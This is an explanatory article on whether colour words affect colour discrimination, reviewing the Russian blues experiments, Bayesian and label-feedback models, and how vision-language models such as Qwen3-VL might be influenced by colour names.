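# Colour words and visual judgement in people and in vision-language models

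## The question and the terms it needs

Russian has two ordinary words for blue, *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) point out in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* that no single Russian word covers both, so a speaker mentioning a blue car has to pick one. English speakers can just say "blue". They can also distinguish "light blue" from "dark blue", and when the researchers asked them to, they put the border in nearly the same place as Russian speakers did.

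Russian speakers have to choose between two words for blue, *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). If having to choose changes which colours they can tell apart, that would support linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak influences how they perceive or think. Researchers often test this hypothesis with colour, and *Perceiving colour through a language lens* (Kapelle and Flecken, 2025) reviews the experiments. The best-known result is that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when one was *goluboy* and the other *siniy* than when both had the same name.

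The same question applies to software that examines a photograph, writes "a blue car", and then decides whether this is the car someone reported stolen. Such software usually relies on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The word "blue" may have no effect on the decision, or it may bias the software towards treating all blue cars alike. If the software has discarded the photograph, it has little information beyond that description.

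### Colour as a continuous space

People can distinguish somewhere between a thousand and two million colours, depending on the conditions of the experiment, according to Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*. Colours vary continuously along three dimensions: hue (red, yellow, green and so on), saturation (how far a colour is from grey) and lightness. Three numbers are therefore enough to specify a colour as a point in a three-dimensional space.

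CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976, is a space of this kind. Its coordinates are L* for lightness, a* for the direction from green to red, and b* for the direction from blue to yellow. The designers wanted equal distances in the space to look like equal differences. The distance between two colours has the symbol ΔE, where E stands for *Empfindung*, German for sensation, and the original formula is ordinary straight-line distance:

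ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

A blue at (50, 10, −40) and a slightly lighter, stronger blue at (53, 10, −44) differ by 3 in lightness and 4 along the blue–yellow axis, so ΔE is √(9 + 16) = 5.

Equal ΔE is only roughly equal perceived difference, and discrimination thresholds can show how roughly. A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer detects at a set rate of success. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) showed eight people three blob-shaped objects at a time, two of the same colour and one of another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing gives one right answer in three, and the researchers set the threshold at the colour distance where people were right two times in three. Thresholds were smallest near the grey of the background and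 grew as colours moved away from it, so a step that is easy to see between two greyish colours can be invisible between two vivid ones. The 1976 ΔE formula matched these thresholds badly, while the 1994 and 2000 versions came much closer. The study tested colours only at constant lightness, but *goluboy* and *siniy* differ largely in lightness, so the spacing of the Russian blues needs a separate check.

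The imprecision matters because every experiment on colour words compares a pair of colours with different names against a pair with the same name. If the first pair also looks slightly further apart, a perceptual effect is wrongly attributed to language. *Misconceptions about colour categories*, a review, attributes much of the conflict in this literature to that problem. Many classic studies used the border between green and blue, which coincides with an axis of the early visual system where sensitivity to hue is high regardless of naming. The review also finds the use of CIELAB circular. CIELAB distances approximate the differences people perceive, so if colour names affect those differences, the effect should already be in the spacing, and equating stimuli by ΔE would partly remove the effect being tested. The review proposes spacing the colours by measured thresholds and then looking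 for effects of naming in a different task.

### Names, boundaries and category effects

A colour category is the range of shades that speakers group under one term. Languages have many colour terms, including specific ones such as *periwinkle* and *burgundy*, so researchers mostly work with basic colour terms, a concept Brent Berlin and Paul Kay introduced in 1969. A basic term is a single word, which rules out *dark blue*, and speakers use it consistently and agree on its use. It applies to all sorts of objects, unlike *blond*, and is not a kind of another colour, as *crimson* is a kind of red. Berlin and Kay held that no language has more than eleven basic terms. English has eleven: white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. Russian is an awkward case for this limit. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026)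 uses a list of twelve Russian terms, including separate words for light and dark blue, and *Florence “blues” are clothed in triple basic terms* describes wider doubts about the limit.

The category boundary is the point on a continuous series of stimuli where the usual name changes. To find it, an experimenter shows the colours many times in random order, asks for a name each time, and looks for the colour that gets each of two names half the time. The boundary depends on which other colours are in the series. Aizenman and colleagues had people in a virtual-reality game strike approaching cubes with either a blue or a green sabre, whichever matched the cube better. When the researchers shifted the range of colours towards blue or green, the boundary shifted in the same direction, but by less. A boundary measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the boundary in another.

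A category effect is better or faster discrimination of two stimuli with different names than of two equally spaced stimuli with the same name. Categorical perception is a sharp change of name at the boundary together with a category effect there. The idea comes from speech research. In 1957 Alvin Liberman and colleagues found that listeners discriminated sounds on a continuum from *b* through *d* to *g* more accurately when the two sounds fell on different sides of a boundary. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the advantage at the boundary to exceed what the naming responses alone would predict. This requirement is justified because an observer who kept only the name of each stimulus, and guessed whenever the names were the same, would also show a category effect.

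The term "categorical perception" suggests a stronger effect than the colour evidence supports. People see gradual changes within a colour category as well as across its border, and naming colours is different from perceiving them categorically. Thresholds, the smallest differences people can detect, do not seem to follow colour names either. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* notes that earlier studies found no category effects for differences close to threshold, while many found them for larger ones. That pattern suggests that the effects arise at a stage of processing after the eye, and *Misconceptions about colour categories* proposes that people attend more closely to differences their language marks. Its author calls this categorical facilitation and says the role of attention is unproven.

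### From pixels to a written answer

Qwen3-VL, a family of VLMs from Alibaba, is a convenient example because the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its parts in detail. An image arrives as a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The VLM's vision encoder divides the grid into small patches and computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each patch. The language model then works on these vectors. By the end of the encoder, the vector for a patch of car door also depends on the patches around it.

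The visual features then go to the connector, which Qwen's developers call a merger. It compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single vector of the size the language model uses. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vector for each. The connector's vectors enter the language model's context like those of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, which gives the language model finer visual detail.

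The language model then passes all these vectors through its layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions, so the vectors for the words "what colour is the car?" can include information from the patches that show the car. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The system selects one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the layers again to produce the next one. Some variants of Qwen3-VL, which the developers call thinking variants, write out reasoning in this way before they answer.

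In a vision-language model, the route from image to answer requires no words before the first token of the answer. Light blue and dark blue patches start as different numbers, and they stay different unless some stage of the network removes the difference.

### Three places where words could act

Words shape the network during training. The Qwen2.5-VL encoder was first trained with a CLIP-style objective, named after an earlier model, in which the vector for each image must be close to the vector for its own caption and far from those for other captions. If the captions call every blue car "blue", this training does little to make the encoder distinguish between shades of blue. Russian captions would do more, because Russian has separate words for light and dark blue. The Qwen3-VL developers trained on web captions, mostly in Chinese and English, that another Qwen model had rewritten in more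 detail, so one VLM's colour vocabulary became part of the next one's training data.

Papers disagree about how much captions matter to an encoder. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports that an encoder trained with language worked better in a VLM than one of the same size trained on images alone, which adapted slowly. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite work in which visual representations learned without language match language-supervised ones. Those comparisons concern general ability. On colour, *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* reports that a network with an architecture modelled on the brain developed different units in its visual areas when it learned with Russian colour labels.

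In a person, the counterpart would be a lasting change in vision after years of speaking a language. Winawer and colleagues doubted that such a change explained their result, because the Russian advantage disappeared under verbal interference, a second task that occupies a person's inner speech during a visual judgement. In their study, participants silently rehearsed a string of digits. If the advantage came from a permanent change in the visual system, it should have persisted during this task.

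Words could also act in the hidden layers while the model answers. Suppose the question is which of two squares matches a third. Before the model writes any word, the vectors for the squares may come to carry something that works like the name "blue", and the comparison may then draw on that name as well as on the shade. A person who silently names colours while looking at them would be doing something similar, which verbal interference is meant to disrupt. In a model, the evidence has to come from a representation probe, which measures the internal vectors instead of the answer. Hidden-layer effects depend on training too, since a network never trained on the word "blue" could not activate it. They are distinct because they should change with the prompt, for example when the question is in Russian, while the network's weights stay the same.

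Finally, words can be text that the system writes and then reads. A describe-then-decide system describes an image in words and then bases its decision on them, with or without the image still available. Xie and Alanwar compare language to lossy compression and illustrate this with a parlour game in which one player describes a picture and another, who cannot see it, draws it. The drawing is usually recognisable but never identical to the picture. Someone who goes to buy paint with a written note of the colour but no sample is in the same position as the second player.

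An online clothes shop might use a VLM to caption suppliers' photographs and a second program to sort the products by colour from those captions. If the VLM captions a sky-blue shirt and a navy shirt as "blue shirt", both go on the same page. If the shop switches to Russian captions, or tells the model that "navy" is an allowed word, the shirts may go on different pages. The words would then have changed the sorting without changing how the images were encoded, since the photographs and the encoder are the same.

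If the second program also receives the photographs, it can in principle correct a vague caption. Whether it does depends on how it weighs the two sources. A cue conflict is an experiment that tests this by making the image and text disagree slightly, so that the answer shows how much weight each receives. Text from a user enters the model by the same route as text the model has written itself, so a colour name in the question could have much the same influence as one in a caption.

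### Where the comparison with people breaks

The human experiments rely heavily on reaction time. Winawer and colleagues left the colours in view until people responded. Nearly all the answers were right, and the effect of language appeared in how long people took. A VLM has no equivalent measure. For an input of a given length, each new token takes about the same computation whether the two blues are far apart or almost identical, so differences in response time would mostly reflect the hardware. A model that reasons in text before answering might write more about a difficult pair, but the length of that text is not a neutral measure, because text is one of the suspected causes. The remaining options are the error rate, which requires pairs hard enough to produce errors, and the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

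ΔE is also based on human vision, because CIELAB approximates colour differences as people see them. A VLM receives pixel values, and two pairs of colours that look equally different to a person may be quite unequally separated in its encoder's representations, for reasons unrelated to colour names.

A VLM has no single native language. The same network answers in English, Chinese and Russian, but was trained on very unequal amounts of each. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the colour names that several models use in different languages and found only eight Russian names that all the models shared. An individual model may well use more, but an experimenter should not assume that a model prompted in Russian names colours as a Russian speaker does. The experimenter should check that the model separates *siniy* from *goluboy* before looking for any effect of the distinction.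 An experimenter can also ask the same network the same question about the same image in Russian and in English, which is an advantage over comparing two groups of people, who differ in more than their language.

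## How a word could change a visual judgement

Suppose a vision-language model, asked in Russian, matches two blues more accurately when they have different names than when they share one. Several explanations would fit this result, and only some involve a change in how the model represents the colours. Theories about people likewise differ on what a word changes and when.

### Four outcomes

Colour names could produce a category effect by improving discrimination between colours with different names or by worsening discrimination between colours with the same name. Suppose people who learn *goluboy* and *siniy* stay as good as before at telling a shade of one from a shade of the other, but get worse at telling two shades of *siniy* apart. They would show a category effect, although learning the words had only made their discrimination worse. To see which change occurred, an experimenter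 needs a baseline, such as the same people's performance before they learned the words. Studies that teach people new categories have found different mixtures of gain and loss, and de Leeuw and colleagues (2016) concluded that neither the difficulty of the stimuli nor the type of test explains why.

Names could also shift a person's estimate of a single colour. For example, someone who sees a greenish blue might later pick a purer blue as the match. This error is a bias towards the centre of the category, the shade that speakers consider the best example of blue. It can occur whether or not the person's ability to tell colours apart has changed.

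Finally, a name could change an observer's answers without changing sensitivity, which is the ability to tell the colours apart. Psychologists measure sensitivity with d′. They take the rate at which an observer says "yes" when that is right and the rate at which the observer says "yes" when it is wrong, convert each to standard deviations on a normal curve, and subtract the second from the first. Suppose a woman sees one of two blues at a time and has to say whether it is the darker one. She says "yes" to 69% of the dark patches and 31% of the light ones, so d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Then a caption calls every patch "dark blue", and her rates rise to 84% and 50%. Her d′ is now 1 − 0 = 1, so the caption changed many of her answers but not her ability to tell the two blues apart.

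### An observer that keeps only the names

Each trial of the matching task presents a colour X and two candidates, A and B. X is a copy of A on half the trials and a copy of B on the other half. The label-only observer uses only the names of the stimuli, so its score shows how well someone could do the task from names alone.

Suppose an observer names X, A and B independently, using word *k* for A with probability p_k and for B with probability q_k. If X's name matches only one candidate's name, the observer picks that candidate. If it matches both or neither, the observer guesses.

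Take the trials on which X is a copy of A. Guesses are right half the time, so accuracy is one half, plus half the difference between two chances: that X's name agrees only with A's, and that it agrees only with B's. Cases where it agrees with both cancel out of that difference. What remains is the chance that X and A get the same name, Σp_k², minus the chance that X and B do, Σp_k q_k:

P(correct, X = A) = 1/2 + 1/2 (Σp_k² − Σp_k q_k)

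When X is a copy of B, Σq_k² replaces Σp_k². The average of the two cases is

P(correct) = 1/2 + 1/4 Σ(p_k − q_k)²

Names alone can produce a large category effect. Suppose there are two words, and speakers call A *siniy* 95% of the time and B *siniy* 90% of the time. The rates differ by 0.05 for each word, and the observer scores 0.501, which is practically chance. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the observer scores 0.82.

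Performance above this curve shows that the observer used information other than the name. The Russian speakers in Winawer and colleagues' experiment were nearly always right, even when the two blues had the same name, so they must have compared shades. Names could still have helped. A person who can answer correctly from the shades on 60% of trials and falls back on names for the rest would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.501 = 0.80 on the same-name pair and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.93 on the other. The shades are equally easy to compare in both pairs, so the whole difference comes from the names.

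The curve can be too low, though, if an observer does not name the three colours independently. The observer's border between two words might drift from trial to trial but stay the same for all three colours within a trial. X would then always get the same name as its copy, and the score would be 1/2 + 1/2 |p − q|, where p and q are the rates at which the two colours in a pair get one of the two words. That gives 0.525 and 0.90 for the two pairs above. An observer could therefore score 0.88 on the second pair, which is higher than the first formula predicts, using only names.

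People may also use more colour words than the experimenter counts. Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (*The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, 2016) asked 20 English speakers how they had remembered colours over a one-second delay. Many had used names, including "teal", "olive green" and "seafoam". A curve calculated from *green* and *blue* alone would underestimate how much words could help these people.

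### Combining a colour with its category

In 1991 Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan asked people to report the location of a dot in a circle. People spontaneously divided the circle into quarters and reported each dot as closer to a central point in its quarter than it really was. In the researchers' model, people combine an imprecise memory of the dot's location with knowledge of the region it was in. Moving an uncertain memory towards the middle of its region reduces the average error.

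Cibelli and colleagues apply this idea to colour. Their model is Bayesian, meaning that it weights each source of information by how certain it is. If *s* is the colour a person saw, μ is the category's centre, σ_m is the uncertainty of the memory and σ_c is the spread of the category, then

estimate = [σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_m²)] × s + [σ_m² / (σ_c² + σ_m²)] × μ

On an illustrative colour scale, green is centred at 50 and blue at 80, the border between them is at 65, and each category has a spread of 10. A person sees a bluish green at 60. While the colour is in view, the uncertainty is low, say 5, so the colour seen gets a weight of 100/125 = 0.8, the centre of green gets 0.2, and the estimate is 58. After a delay, the uncertainty has grown to 10, so the two weights are equal and the estimate is 55.

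A greenish blue at 70 moves the other way, to 72 and then to 75. The gap between it and the bluish green grows from 10 to 20, while two greens at 50 and 60 end up only 5 apart. Near the border both names partly apply, so the full model averages the two shifts, weighted by how well each name fits. This makes the effect smaller, and the bluish green ends at 57.7 instead of 55.

The wider gap across the border helps discrimination only if people recorded the category separately from the shade, as the model assumes. If they worked out the name afterwards from the same noisy memory of the shade, the name would add no information. Within a category, the weighting narrows the gap between shades but also shrinks the noise. In the example both fall by half, so d′ between two remembered greens stays the same.

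People lose some accuracy when they compare a remembered colour with colours in front of them. Suppose someone sees one of two greens, at 55 and 60, and then has to pick it out of the pair from memory. If they saw the 60, they remember it as 55, which is the wrong answer, but if they saw the 55, they remember it as 52.5, which is further from the wrong answer. The same pair should therefore be harder when the less typical green, the 60, comes first. Hanley and Roberson found this asymmetry when they reanalysed earlier memory experiments, and Cibelli and colleagues reproduced it with their model. The label-only observer also shows a small asymmetry. For names used at rates of 0.95 and 0.90, it scores 0.52 when the more consistently named colour comes first and 0.48 when the other does.

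The main prediction is that categories matter more as uncertainty grows. Cibelli and colleagues had 20 participants match colours between yellow and purple on a colour wheel, either with the original in view or from memory after a delay. Errors were larger from memory, and a model with both *green* and *blue* as categories fitted best in each condition. Its advantage over a model without categories was much clearer in the memory condition, where its mean squared error was 0.00042, compared with 0.00099 for the model without categories.

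They also modelled earlier memory tests of speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. A model built from Berinmo names fitted these results better (error 0.0017) than one built from English names (error 0.0080). The researchers had rescaled the model's scores to the range of the human ones, so the fit is better evidence of which pairs are easy than of the size of the advantage.

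Cibelli and colleagues suggest that some experiments failed to replicate because people saw the colours too clearly for categories to matter. That is possible, but almost any failure could be explained this way unless the experimenter deliberately varies how uncertain people are about the colours.

Uncertainty can arise even without a long delay. Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others*, tested 180 hues spaced evenly around a circle in CIELAB. The average bias was 5.61 degrees (ΔE of about 3.7) after a delay of 0.9 seconds and 2.84 degrees (ΔE of about 1.9) with the original patch in view. In both conditions, responses were biased away from category borders and towards category centres. Bae and colleagues argue that the bias starts in perception and that memory amplifies it, though they accept that people may need memory briefly even to look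 from the patch to the colour wheel. Only three people did the delayed task, and eight did the task with the patch in view. CIELAB's uneven spacing may also contribute to the bias, since errors spread further on the side where neighbouring colours look more alike.

Kelly and Heit (2014), in *Representational shifts made visible*, found a shift in the opposite direction, with colours remembered as further from the category's centre. In four experiments, 205 people studied single colour patches and then judged whether a test patch was old or new. The shift appeared even when people had rated how much they liked the colours instead of naming them. Recognising a patch is a different task from reproducing it, which may explain the conflict, but an experimenter should not assume that names always pull colours towards the centre.

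A similar weighted average could describe how a system combines a photograph with a caption. The worse the photograph, the more the caption should count, and cue-conflict experiments can test this.

### Names that feed back into vision

In the Bayesian models, the category is needed only when a person produces an estimate. According to Gary Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis, the name acts earlier, while the person is still looking. Lupyan (2012) proposes in *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition* that seeing a green object activates the word "green", and that this activity feeds back to alter the visual representation, temporarily making greens more like one another and less like other colours.

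Lupyan wanted to explain how language could affect basic vision and yet lose that effect so easily, as when verbal interference removed the Russian speakers' advantage. According to the label-feedback hypothesis, interference keeps the colour name less active. The hypothesis also predicts that hearing the name will strengthen its effect.

Lila Gleitman, a psychologist of language, argued instead that if blocking language removes the difference between speakers, their perception was the same all along. Lupyan replies that this assumes a strict separation between verbal and non-verbal processing, which he rejects. But the loss of the advantage does not prove him right, because people who used names only when choosing an answer would lose it too. In *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language*, Perry and Lupyan (2013) also admit that "no one is sure how" verbal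 interference works.

Timing offers another kind of evidence. B differs about equally in shape from b and p, but shares a name only with b. When both letters appeared together, people were as fast to call B and b different as B and p. When the second letter came at least 150 milliseconds after the first, B and b became the harder pair. Lupyan takes this to mean that the name needs time to change the letter's representation. The delay may instead have given the shared name time to interfere with the answer "different", which would require no change in vision.

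In a small simulation of the mechanism, Lupyan trained a network to name two categories, which he called chairs and tables, and then compared its visual representations in three conditions. When he cut the feedback from the names, the categories separated only as far as the objects' own features allowed. They separated more clearly when the network supplied the name, and most clearly when Lupyan supplied it. A drawback is that representations more typical of a category keep less of what is particular to each object. In another of his experiments, people who labelled pictures of chairs and tables were later worse at recognising those pictures.

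Critics doubt that the effect works in real time. The review *Neurolinguistic Relativity* (2016) calls a real-time effect a strong assumption and points to lasting changes in the brain as the alternative. *Semantic influences on object detection* (2025) notes that supporting experiments often paired the same word with the same picture many times, so people may have learned to respond to a simple visual feature without seeing the object as a whole.

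In a VLM such as Qwen3-VL, colour names cannot affect the vision encoder. They could still alter the image's vectors inside the language model, but only if they come before the image in the prompt. A name placed after the image can affect only the later steps, including the comparison and the answer.

### Learning one word or two

Learning a word could also leave permanent changes, unlike feedback, which is temporary. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello and colleagues simulated such learning in a network of 15,000 artificial cells, arranged in 12 areas that correspond to regions of the human cortex. They represented each colour as a pattern of 22 active cells in the first visual area. The patterns for light and dark blue shared about five cells, as did those for two greens, while the patterns for a blue and a green shared about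 one.

The network first received the colours and the sounds of the words separately, a thousand times each. The researchers then copied it and trained the copies on colours and words together. In the "Russian" copy each blue had its own word, while in the "English" copy the two blues shared a word. The two greens shared a word in both copies. The connection between two cells grew stronger when both were active and weaker when only one was, so colours that shared a word came to activate more of the same cells.

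The researchers measured the network before it learned any colour names, so they could tell that learning different words for two colours increased the distance between them, while learning a shared word reduced it. In the visual areas, the distance between the two blues was 7.27 before naming. It rose to 7.62 in the Russian copies, which learned a separate word for each blue, and fell to 7.02 in the English copies, which learned one word for both. The distance between the greens, which shared a word in both languages, fell from 7.18 to about 6.75 in both sets of copies.

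These changes are small, between 3 and 6 per cent. The Russian and English copies differed far more in the hub areas, where activity from vision and language meets. The difference between the blues there was 7.17 in the Russian copies and 3.26 in the English ones. Part of that gap is expected, because showing a colour also activates the cells for its word, so two blues with different words will differ in the hub areas even if the visual areas respond as before. The small changes in the visual areas are therefore better evidence that naming changed vision.

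The networks did not perform a discrimination task, and a greater distance between two patterns makes them easier to tell apart only if the noise has not grown too. Each colour had only two shades, so there was no continuous series in which to find a boundary. Tomasello and colleagues also excluded three of the 16 networks because the circuits for different colours had merged in them.

The gain from separate words may depend on how much the inputs overlap. In an earlier simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, giving each object its own name slightly reduced the number of cells specific to it. That network had learned three overlapping objects instead of two, with half of each object's cells in common. Tomasello and colleagues attribute the difference partly to this larger overlap. Separate words for light and dark blue might therefore have a different effect in a network whose starting representations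 of the two colours were more alike.

### Sensitivity that needs no words

In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect category effects in any network that learns to classify well. Training usually minimises a classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the classifier gives the right category a lower probability. They show that this loss has two parts. The first depends on how well the last step reads the category from the network's activity, and the second is smallest when that activity carries as much information about the category as possible.

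For a wide network and stimuli that vary along one dimension *x*, such as hue, that information is approximately

I(category; activity) = I(category; x) − 1/2 ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

The first term on the right is the information the stimulus itself carries, and the integral is what the network loses. P(x) is how common each stimulus is. F_code measures how much the network's activity changes when *x* changes slightly, and so how easily the network can tell neighbouring stimuli apart. F_cat measures how quickly the category probabilities change:

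F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

where P(y|x) is the probability of category *y* given *x*, and P′ is its slope.

If the probabilities of two names follow an S-shaped logistic curve, F_cat is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of either name. This product is 0.0475 where one name has a probability of 95%, and 0.25, about five times larger, at the boundary, where each name has a probability of one half. A network that cannot be equally sensitive everywhere therefore loses least if F_code is large where F_cat is large, making it most sensitive to small differences near the boundary. Researchers have measured this pattern in trained networks.

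When one category is more spread out than the other, the peak in discrimination falls slightly to one side of the boundary. An experiment that tested only the pair centred on the boundary could therefore miss the peak.

The argument does not require words. The categories could be "ripe" and "unripe", or two unnamed buttons. A network that sorted berries by colour could become more sensitive to colour differences near the boundary between ripe and unripe, without any training on language. For people, *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (2019) attributes the basic colour categories to cells in the eye and visual cortex, not to naming. Tomasello and colleagues likewise cite evidence that infants perceive colours categorically before they learn language.

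Words can still supply the categories, because language models also train with cross-entropy, and a colour name that comes next in a caption acts much like a category label. But the theory applies less directly to a VLM. It assumes a network that only classifies and has adapted fully to its data, while a VLM must also describe shapes, read text and sometimes report that two blues differ. On its own, extra sensitivity near a colour boundary would therefore be weak evidence for an effect of words. The evidence would be much stronger if the extra sensitivity appeared at the border between *goluboy* and *siniy* in a network trained on Russian captions, but not in one trained on English captions of the same photographs.

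## Do speakers of different languages discriminate colours differently?

Studies of language and colour discrimination have mostly compared groups of people who grew up speaking different languages.

Kay and Kempton (1984), in *What Is the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, compared speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico. Each person looked at three colour chips, A, B and C, and picked the most different one. Kempton later explained in *Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis color test* (1994) that A and B were slightly easier for the human eye to tell apart than B and C, but that English has a boundary between colour words between B and C, and Tarahumara does not. English speakers picked C, while Tarahumara speakers picked A or split evenly.

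The English speakers may have made difficult choices by asking which chip had a different name. Kay and Kempton tested this with a second experiment in which the names could not help. The effect disappeared when people saw only two chips at a time and compared the middle chip with one neighbour for greenness and with the other for blueness.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1994 that results of this kind were banal. He reasoned that people with no clear basis for choosing will fall back on names, and that people who remember a colour as both an image and a word will remember it slightly better. A stronger test therefore needed a question with a right answer and colours that stayed in view.

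### The Russian blues experiment

Winawer and colleagues designed their experiment to address this objection. They recruited 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers in the Boston area, and analysed 21 from each group after excluding those who answered wrongly or slowly on a quarter or more of their trials. The Russian speakers had learned English between the ages of 7 and 21.

The researchers made a series of 20 blues from light to dark. On each trial, a person saw one square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. The wrong square was two steps away from the right one in near pairs and four steps away in far pairs. Witthoft and Winawer (2003) had already used this display to test 22 English speakers on colours at the border between blue and green.

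Each participant did 136 trials in each of three conditions. In one, they only matched colours. In another, they memorised eight digits and rehearsed them silently over eight colour trials, then picked the right series from two that differed by one digit. In the third, they kept in mind a four-by-four grid with four black squares. The grid task controlled for the distraction of doing two things at once. In a pretest, the two memory tasks were about equally hard, with 95% correct for grids and 96% for digits.

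After the matching task, people sorted each of the 20 blues twice. Russian speakers sorted them as *goluboy* or *siniy*, and English speakers as light or dark blue. The researchers used these answers to find each person's boundary between the two categories. They counted a pair as having different names if it crossed that boundary or included the boundary colour, and analysed the nine near and nine far pairs closest to it. The average boundary was at colour 8.7 for Russian speakers and 8.6 for English speakers.

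The mean reaction times for near pairs, in milliseconds, were as follows. For English speakers, "different names" means one light blue and one dark blue.

| Speakers | Second task | Different names | Same name | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 |
| Russian | Grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 108 |
| Russian | Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | −65 |
| English | None | 900 | 914 | 14 |
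| English | Grid | 911 | 922 | 11 |
| English | Digits | 952 | 955 | 3 |

Russian speakers matched colours faster across their boundary, both without a second task and with the grid. With the digits, the advantage disappeared and tended to reverse, though not significantly (p = 0.076). English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition. Russian speakers also had no advantage for far pairs. Without a second task, their averages for these pairs were 998 and 999 milliseconds.

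### Why the argument needs three factors

On its own, the 124-millisecond advantage could come from uneven spacing of the blues. The English speakers' results make this less likely, because they saw the same squares and had almost the same boundary. But they were also faster overall, at 938 milliseconds against 1,085, and slower people tend to show larger differences between conditions.

Rehearsing digits is a useful test because it changes the Russian speakers' use of language without changing the speakers or the colours. If the advantage came only from uneven spacing, it should remain during the rehearsal. If it disappeared because any second task is distracting, it should also disappear during the grid task.

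The argument therefore rests on a three-way interaction among language, category and interference. Rehearsing digits should reduce the advantage for colours with different names more in Russian speakers than in English speakers. For near pairs, it reduced the advantage by 189 milliseconds in Russian speakers and by 15 in English speakers (11 according to the means in the table), a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.036). When Winawer and colleagues compared rehearsing digits with the grid task instead, the reductions were 173 and 14 milliseconds (p = 0.038).

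Both p-values are fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the groups were small. About a third of the 189 milliseconds comes from the reversal during rehearsal, which would not occur if the advantage had simply disappeared. Winawer and colleagues suggest that people may have kept trying to name the colours even when rehearsing the digits interfered.

Without a second task, Russian speakers were faster on near pairs with different names than on near pairs with the same name, but they also made nearly twice as many mistakes (87% correct, compared with 93%). Winawer and colleagues argue that people were not simply trading accuracy for speed, because accuracy changed little between the grid and digit conditions while reaction times changed a great deal. The groups also still differed in reaction times after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

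This pattern could still arise if people sometimes used the colour names to answer. Someone who notices that one square is *siniy* and the other *goluboy* can answer quickly, but names are least reliable near the boundary, so some quick answers will be wrong.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, suspected that dark blues had produced the effect. On a light background, people find it harder to see a small step in lightness between two dark colours than between two lighter ones. Winawer and colleagues had averaged response times for same-name pairs from both sides of the boundary. If people responded very slowly to the darkest pairs, especially in the slower Russian group, those pairs would have raised the same-name average even if language had no effect.

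This explanation works only if the dark pairs are disproportionately slow. If reaction times rose steadily from light to dark, the fast pairs on one side of the boundary would offset the slow pairs on the other. The digit result is also hard to explain this way, since rehearsing digits should not make dark pairs easier to match. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes did not repeat the digit or grid conditions, so their experiments test the basic advantage but not the effect of interference.

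Their first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 English-speaking controls at the University of Aberdeen. Their monitor could show only 15 of the 20 blues, and they chose their own background because the original paper did not specify one. They used only near pairs, but showed each of 13 pairs 40 times, whereas Winawer and colleagues had shown each pair four times per condition.

Russian speakers took 734 milliseconds on average, and the controls were 112 milliseconds faster. Matching across the category boundary was not reliably faster than matching within a category (p = 0.29), and the groups did not differ reliably in this respect (p = 0.28). Participants were slower on the dark pairs, as the researchers had suspected.

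However, both groups had mixed language backgrounds, so they did not provide a clean comparison between two languages. Most of the Russian speakers came from the Baltic states and had learned Estonian, Lithuanian or Latvian as young children. Only 11 of the 18 controls had English as their first language.

The analysis also left out responses slower than 1,500 milliseconds, a stricter limit than the three seconds Winawer and colleagues allowed. When Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes included the slow responses and used one boundary for everyone, responses at the boundary were faster among the Russian speakers (p = 0.045) and in the two groups combined (p = 0.031). This was one of several extra analyses, and they found no difference when they included the slow responses but kept each person's own boundary.

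For the second experiment, the researchers published their plan in advance and tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. This time they used two series, one crossing from *siniy* to *goluboy* and one from *goluboy* to *zelyony* (green). The second series, which varied only in hue, let them check whether the task could detect a category effect at a more widely accepted boundary.

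People took 567 milliseconds at the border between the two blues, and leaving the boundary out of the statistical model changed the estimate by only one millisecond. The blue-green result is harder to interpret because it depends on the analysis. Across all reaction times, people responded faster to different-name pairs than to same-name pairs (p < 0.001), but a model that allowed for differences between people and between colour pairs showed no effect of the boundary (p = 0.81). Much of the apparent advantage arose because people were slower on the bluer pairs in general.

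The paper's summary reports a speed advantage at the blue-green boundary but none at the boundary between the two Russian blues. The second analysis weakens this contrast. If the task did not clearly show a category effect between blue and green, the lack of one between the two blues is weaker evidence that no such effect exists.

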